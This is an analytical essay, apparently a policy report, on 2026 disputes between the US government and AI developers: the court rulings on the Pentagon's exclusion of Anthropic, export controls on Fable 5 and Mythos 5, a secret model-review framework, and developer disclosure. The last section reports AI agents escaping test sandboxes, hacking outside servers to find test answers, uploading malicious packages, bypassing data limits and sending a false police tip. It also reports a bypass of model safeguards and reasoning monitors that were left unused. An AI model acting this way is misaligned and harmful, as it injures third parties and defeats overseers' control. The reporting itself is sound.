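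The judges were also reviewing different acts. Lin had to rule on the president's order and Hegseth's social media post as well as the formal designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, so the posts mattered there only as evidence of the reasons for a later document.

These differences explain how Anthropic could win under one statute and lose under the other, but they don't fully explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to the same dispute.

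### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Under the test Lin applied on August 27, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Proof that it lawfully *could* have done so isn't enough.

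This test suits frontier AI better than the selective-prosecution test because a company with good enough evidence of motive can win without pointing to a comparable rival.

Officials had supplied much of that evidence themselves. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and promised the military a "more patriotic" replacement. The formal case for the designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

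Hostile remarks alone would not have decided the case. Lin contrasted it with another 2026 case, in which an appeals court found that a few hostile remarks accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate security basis. She therefore examined whether the Pentagon had such a basis for excluding Anthropic.

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff testified in writing that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that the real concern was a future version with hidden changes, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model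 whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin found no record of anyone in the Pentagon raising a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael dated his memo March 2, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters.

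Lin also thought that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. The best example is an email Michael sent to Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael probably would not have wanted a contract with a company he considered a likely saboteur.

Her other examples are less persuasive. She reasoned that Hegseth could not have thought Anthropic a threat if he was considering using the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential. But an essential supplier that might fail the military is a bigger worry than a dispensable one. She also cited the government's talks with Anthropic from April about its new Mythos model. But officials may want a powerful model for finding software flaws and still not want its maker's products in weapons systems.

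Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything else. She held that before acting, the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond, but she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Even critics of the designation accept some of this argument. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but granted that Claude poses "concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government.

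### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority took "manipulate" in its neutral sense. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, quotes the definition the judges adopted: "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that definition, so the exclusion was lawful even though the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

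On the facts, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had several times stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

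Lin had read similar evidence differently. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

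The majority gave much more weight to future versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had pressed Anthropic's lawyer on this at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different". Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but that is less reassuring if the Pentagon will soon need a new one, which Anthropic will train. The Pentagon's tests might catch a hidden change, but nobody can test for everything a model might refuse to do in a war.

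The majority did not think the lack of advance notice invalidated the exclusion. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The judges reasoned that hearing Anthropic earlier would have changed nothing, since it had made its case and lost. Lin had declined to assume this when considering similar failures. A company may have less chance of persuading the secretary after he has announced a "final" decision than before.

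In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law should mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. In her reading, Congress was not thinking of a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat" too.

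Only Lin ruled that the designation was illegal punishment for speech. Henderson dissented on other grounds, although she had said in May that she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach".

### Was it the speech or the contract?

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. In April, an unsigned D.C. Circuit order from a panel that included Henderson had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

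Anthropic would probably have kept its contracts if it had accepted the Pentagon's clause, even while campaigning loudly for AI regulation. It had already campaigned for years while the Pentagon gave it clearances and money. Hegseth also said in his ultimatum, two days before Amodei's public refusal, that accepting the clause would avert the designation. This is good evidence for the majority's view.

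The government told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public. Nobody can check this, since no other developer is known to have refused quietly, and Michael's memo counts Anthropic's public statements against the company. Under Lin's test, the government had to prove its claim, and she found that it hadn't.

She also relied on a filing in which the government said the worry about hidden changes existed regardless of what the contract allowed. She concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by accepting the terms, which is doubtful given the ultimatum. But the filing does weaken the government's position, because if a signed contract would not have made Claude safer to use, the refusal to sign is a poor explanation for calling it unsafe.

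The two courts also considered different speech. Lin considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, whereas the majority's central finding concerned Anthropic's support for regulation. An official may not care what a company thinks about AI regulation and still want to punish it for embarrassing him publicly. The majority's finding addresses retaliation for Anthropic's views on regulation much more directly than retaliation for its public criticism. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic makes the related complaint that the majority overlooked the Pentagon's own words.

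On this record, the Pentagon seems to have broken with Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and Anthropic's public defiance probably made the punishment harsher. Dropping a supplier over a contract term is ordinary procurement, even when the supplier refuses for political reasons. The argument that the government retaliated is strongest for the measures that went further than a dissatisfied customer needs to go.

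### Beyond the Pentagon's own purchases

Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and her orders never required it to use Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another company. The government's measures went further to varying degrees:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon stops buying Claude | The Pentagon | Nobody disputes its right to do so |
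| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
| President's order | Every federal agency | Found retaliatory by Lin, who granted relief against the agencies |
| Hegseth's post on contractors | Every military contractor, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful, as the government conceded |

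Binding contractors as well has a reasonable security justification, because a flaw in a weapons system is just as dangerous if a subcontractor put it there. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with this risk. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned the problem and that existing rules on subcontractors seemed to cover it. No such security argument supports a ban at the housing finance regulator or a ban on a defence company using Claude in its civilian business.

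In court, government lawyers described the section 3252 label as much narrower than Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update for contractors, reports that the lawyers said companies could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his post when Lin ruled in August, and she pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the post quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

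Contractors therefore had to decide whether to rely on the statute, what the lawyers said or the post. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. They also feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process.

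These groups had an interest in the outcome, and Anthropic's forecast of losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue was part of its case for relief. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since grown and that the company was still speaking freely. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures within a month. The longer-term commercial damage is therefore unknown, but the first reactions show that companies will act on an official's post before anyone establishes whether it is lawful.

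The safety consequences may reach further than the financial ones. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon had explained where Claude fails and why those failures led Anthropic to set its limits, which a military buyer needs to know. The majority upheld the exclusion because of the contractual limits, not Amodei's warnings. But a developer's lawyers might still conclude that it is safest to sign the clause and say less about what the model can't do.

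### What deference leaves undecided

American judges give the executive branch extra latitude on national security because they lack its information and expertise, and because elected officials answer for the consequences. The D.C. Circuit invoked this principle from the start, declining in April to suspend the exclusion after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an armed conflict. In September the majority wrote that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary.

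Lin accepted the principle too, but held that it could not make up for officials' lack of an articulable reason to expect sabotage. She was evidently worried about the implications of the government's argument. At a hearing, she asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Party does not fully explain the judges' rulings. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and President Biden appointed Lin, which invites suspicion of partisanship, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

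A finding of "ample support" means that the Pentagon had enough evidence to see a risk, not that Anthropic would ever have interfered with an operation or that Claude was riskier than its competitors. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading each of them "manipulates" its product. The law could therefore cover all of them, which leaves unexplained why officials excluded only one. Anthropic's refusal of the clause distinguishes it, and the majority found that sufficient. But neither court tested whether the Pentagon would have labelled a politically friendlier company that refused the same clause.

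Higher courts may still revisit the rest. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than groups the government lists as foreign terrorists. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. The government had also appealed Lin's first order, from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

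## How the US government decided on model releases in 2026

The Pentagon cases concerned what the government buys, but in the summer of 2026 officials also influenced when everyone else could use new models. They set up a voluntary testing scheme, forced two of Anthropic's models offline, asked OpenAI to hold one back, and kept their criteria secret. Critics see this as the start of a licensing system that officials could use against companies they dislike. The administration describes it as voluntary cooperation in response to a new danger. Unlike in the Pentagon cases, there is no court record of officials' reasons to help determine which account is right.

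### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help people fix those flaws or exploit them to break into banks or hospitals. President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era rule that required developers to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. After the Mythos announcement, he wanted the government to receive some of that information again.

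The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, giving officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well models can attack computers. A model that crosses a threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

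The 30 days come before release to the partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. Many press reports instead described the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the investor David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, dropped his opposition to the order once officials cut the period to 30.

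The order's promise not to create a licensing requirement applies only to the section that sets up the scheme, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to claim rights in court, so a developer could not sue officials merely for departing from the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

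### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

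On Friday evening, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

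The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

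### Was the danger real?

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, someone who defeated those safeguards completely would have something close to Mythos. The Next Web also mentions a reported concern, based on anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness.

Officials may also have tried milder measures first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's reporting that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials issued an order only after he refused, they were escalating as regulators normally do, and politics isn't needed to explain the order.

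From the first evening, Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the one exploit demonstration that had caused alarm.

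Anthropic had some outside support. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the Amazon findings and wrote that they were "not a jailbreak" but the kind of work defenders need. Anthropic had shown her the findings, so she was not a reviewer both sides had chosen.

The tests on other models show that what Amazon demonstrated was mild, but they don't rule out that the same method could have produced something worse. On June 12, three days after the model's release, officials had a report that its safeguards had failed at least once. They could reasonably have wanted to know how far the failure went before letting the public keep using the model.

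That reason weakened as testing continued. Anthropic concluded that the method had unlocked no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown, but the public has only Anthropic's account of their opinion.

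An export control was also an odd remedy, because an American criminal could bypass the safeguards as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence service was unlikely to give its real nationality when opening an account. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the safeguards. But it took effect within hours, which new legislation or a formal rule could not have done.

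### Politics, security or a shortage of experts

The administration that issued the order had spent the spring fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. The Brennan Center notes that the order raised questions about whether the dispute had influenced it, though allies of the administration denied this.

Some of the facts look suspicious. The Commerce Department had only a consultative role in the new testing scheme, and it acted before that scheme existed. It gave no written reasons beyond national security. Anthropic had also cooperated by letting the US government, a British government institute and private testers probe Fable's safeguards before the launch.

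Other facts make a vendetta seem less likely. The report came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and had no obvious motive to want them banned. The order did not cover Anthropic's other products. The controls ended in less than three weeks, and the conditions Lutnick announced concerned security, not the company's opinions. A political motive is still possible, since officials who distrust a company may be quicker to believe bad reports about its product.

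Incompetence could also explain much of what happened. The administration had cut the staff of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third. Axios reported that the federal testing centre had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year. Government and industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Without enough experts, officials might treat a trivial flaw as an emergency no matter which company reported it.

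Anthropic warned more broadly that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases, because no developer knows how to make a model that resists every bypass. The argument is self-interested but important. When every company breaks a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, much as police can stop any driver they like when everyone exceeds the speed limit.

### Comparing Fable with GPT-5.6

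The government more likely singled out Fable because of the power of the model underneath its safeguards than to favour OpenAI. Tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report, and the government did not restrict it. But officials also left two of Anthropic's own models, Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sale, when they could have restricted those too if they wanted to hurt the company.

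A fair comparison therefore requires another company's model of similar power, and the closest is GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone on June 26. Instead it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for this. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

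| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Known reason | A reported bypass of its safeguards | None published |
| What officials used | An export control order | A request |
| Company's response | Obeyed, after reportedly resisting requests to withdraw the model | Agreed |
| Delay or loss of general access | 19 days | At least 12 days |
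| Known conditions for release | Commitments on security and standards | None published |

The two companies lost similar amounts of time. On June 26, when the government allowed Mythos back and OpenAI began its preview, both could offer their most powerful models only to selected partners. This is evidence against simple favouritism. OpenAI appears on Public Citizen's list of donors to Trump's inauguration, and officials still delayed its flagship product by nearly two weeks in a competitive market.

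The government nevertheless treated Anthropic more harshly. A legal order forced Anthropic to switch off a product people were already using, while OpenAI only postponed a launch. The companies' conduct could explain the difference, because OpenAI did as officials asked and Anthropic reportedly didn't. But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after Anthropic shut off its models. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have agreed so readily in June without that example, or what officials would have done if it had refused. As in the Pentagon dispute, there is no case of a company on good terms with the government refusing a request to compare with Anthropic's.

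Google and Meta provide little evidence so far. Axios wrote in July that other developers were "poised to face the same process", which implies they had not yet been through it. Google, one of the three leading developers, would be a better test than Meta if it released a model with comparable cyber abilities and someone reported a comparable weakness.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI had a more visible failure. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X, which Musk also controlled, got xAI's Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases of children, without their consent. Musk had been among the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign.

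Foreign authorities reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation and demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The federal government did not order Grok offline that month. Hegseth announced on January 12, the same day Ofcom opened its investigation, that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

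Officials tolerated a failure that had already injured people, then shut down Fable five months later over harm that might happen. The cases differ in too many ways for this contrast to show political selection. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and sexual images of private citizens are not that kind of danger. Other laws deal with such images, and the federal law requiring platforms to remove them on request did not take full effect until May 2026. The possible scale of harm also differs, since a successful cyberattack could shut down a hospital.

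The Pentagon's decision to adopt Grok is a slightly better comparison, because the Pentagon also excluded Anthropic for being unreliable. But officials could argue that misuse of an image tool on a social network is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a military network. They had also objected to Anthropic's restrictions, while Grok's problem was having too few. A convincing test would be whether the Commerce Department acted on a reported bypass of an xAI model's safeguards against cyberattacks.

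### The unpublished framework and the public accord

The administration finished the framework on schedule. An official confirmed this on August 3 but would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but would stay private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and staff from leading technology companies discussed the final version at the White House the next day.

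Smaller developers and those that release open models mostly missed these briefings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) relays their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to guess what the framework contains.

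The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House science office handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but almost all of the text was blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

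Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

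Officials withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications inside the government. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. That report may have been wrong, or only some passages may be classified. But the government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe for the framework, since the June order had already published its outline.

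On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a different document, which the public can read. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies committed to set up strong internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the audits.

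Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump posted the accord online and promised to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The accord left open turning its steps into law "over time". Amodei, who signed alongside Musk, said that how to deal with the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

The accord is at least formally even-handed, since all six companies accepted the same commitments, but it covers only how companies behave. The framework for how officials will treat a new model is the document that could restrain favouritism, and it remains secret.

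### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set a secret standard, help choose who gets early access, and have shown that they can remove a model from the market. The think tank reasons that after June 12, OpenAI could not treat a request from the same government as optional. It accepts that the controls on Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects that no statute limits this power and that this administration has a record of using federal power against its opponents.

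Libertarians have reached much the same conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some respects than a formal one. Londoño opposes creating an agency to approve AI the way drugs are approved, but such an agency would at least have to explain its decisions publicly, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Anthropic instead had to get the controls lifted through private talks.

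Londoño also takes the episode as a warning to companies that won't submit to testing, but Anthropic had submitted to testing. If Politico's reporting is right, the company got into trouble by refusing a later request to withdraw the model. Other developers might instead conclude that tests before release offer no protection and that they need to agree to whatever officials ask next.

The article in Just Security offers a broader theory of a "Chokepoint State", in which a government controls access to something others need and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. In this case, the government controls early access to the best models. According to the article, the largest developers cooperate because partnership with the government gives them official standing and keeps smaller competitors out.

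The article appeared before the export controls, and events since then fit it only partly. It would predict the private briefings for large companies, but the first company to suffer was one of the insiders. The article also predicted that courts would block any compulsory system without a basis in statute. On June 12 officials avoided that problem by using a power Congress had already granted, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

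In July the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements can be true. Fable needed an export licence until June 30, so its return depended on approval, while OpenAI had received only a request, which it could lawfully have ignored. Whether companies need official approval in practice depends on what would happen to one that ignored such a request.

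Defenders can also point out that the order gave officials until August to build a testing process, but the models arrived in June. Altman told CNBC that the government's handling of GPT-5.6 had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn from this first attempt. He had good reason to be polite, since OpenAI will have more models to release, but his praise is somewhat credible because he had publicly called the original request bad news.

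There is also a case for keeping the process informal. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that Sean Cairncross, whose office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, warned in October against overregulating AI. He argued for closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure. Officials can revise an informal arrangement in days when a new model surprises them, while a statute might take years to amend. These arguments are a good defence of improvising in June, but a weaker defence of secrecy in November, when officials had had a finished framework for three months.

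The critics have shown that officials could favour some companies without anyone finding out, but not that they did. OpenAI's delay suggests that, at least in June, concern about powerful models extended to a company on better terms with the White House.

### Rules that outsiders cannot check

Secret criteria can weaken incentives even if officials apply them fairly. In the earlier example, a $20 million safety measure saved a developer $36 million in expected penalties. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that officials care about that measure, the expected saving falls to $18 million, which is less than the measure costs.

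Some secrecy is justified. If officials published their tests of hacking ability, attackers could learn which skills the tests miss, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. But attackers would gain nothing from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take, what kind of evidence officials need, or how a company can appeal, and these details would let outsiders recognise unequal treatment. Anthropic asked for a process of this kind in June.

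Outside government, only the companies that have seen the framework could currently tell if officials departed from it, and these companies depend on the same officials for their next release. Even they may not know where the threshold is, because the June order lets officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Because the category of trusted partners is undefined, officials could also favour some customers over others. A bank that gets early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before attackers have the same tool, while its competitors have to wait. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman noticed that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early. The advice is sensible, but it leads companies to spend money on access to officials, as the theory of selective enforcement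 predicts.

The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but without a published list or criteria, voters could not rule it out.

Three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it exempts open models, which anyone can download and run. There are practical reasons to exempt them, since they have lagged behind the best closed models and many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to volunteer for American tests. The exemption also spares smaller companies a burden, so their absence from the White House briefings matters less.

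The exemption for open models makes the rule depend on how a developer distributes a model as well as on how dangerous the model is. If an open model reached the abilities of Mythos, the government would have no agreed chance to examine it before release, and nobody could recall it afterwards. A published exemption would at least be open to every company on the same terms, but officials can quietly narrow an unpublished one as soon as a company they dislike begins to rely on it.

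Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner added that the framework might even prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that tested Fable before its release.

The day after the export controls, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might keep more of their models to themselves and become less willing to discuss weaknesses with officials, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic's first response was instead to promise that it would tell the government about serious bypasses quickly and give it earlier access to models. But it worked out those promises while it needed the government's permission to resume selling its best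 models, so they are poor evidence of what a company would choose to reveal without that pressure.

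## What developers disclosed and how their safety work changed

The self-reporting model predicts that a developer will stop reporting problems once it expects officials to use its reports against it. By July 2026 Anthropic had more reason to expect this than any of its rivals, because the Pentagon had excluded it and the Commerce Department had forced its best models offline. OpenAI was on better terms with the government. That summer both companies discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies' responses are a rough test of the prediction.

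### Break-ins during testing

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated system meant to keep its actions from affecting the real world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this isolation failed in July. Agents stuck on practice tasks used an internal software store as a message board to share tricks for reaching the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

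According to the account, one OpenAI team had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July didn't realise how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

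Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, so OpenAI did not choose when it became public. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so the next day.

That admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the search found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open while Claude was told it was in a simulation. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. In a September follow-up assessment, Anthropic released one of the transcripts and reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real.

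Older incidents at OpenAI also came to light in September. In May, a flood of malicious packages had forced the volunteers behind RubyGems, a public library of code, to suspend new accounts. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that outside researchers now blamed OpenAI's agents. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described further undisclosed attacks, including some on Australian government sites. Agents had broken into an Australian health data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it for almost three months. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the company apologised on September 29 for not telling officials sooner.

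| Incident | Who revealed the developer's role | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI, after the victim had announced the attack | July 21 |
| Anthropic models and three outside organisations | Anthropic | July 30 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute | August 4 |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | Outside researchers | September |
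| OpenAI agents and the Australian health portal | The Australian government | September |
| Anthropic models and US government websites | Anthropic, with details from the agencies | October 9 |

### The White House demands reports

The last of these incidents drew the sharpest American response. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed limits on their access to data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Another filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. A department official said nobody had processed the applications and the model had not hacked any system. Anthropic described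 the real-world impact as minimal.

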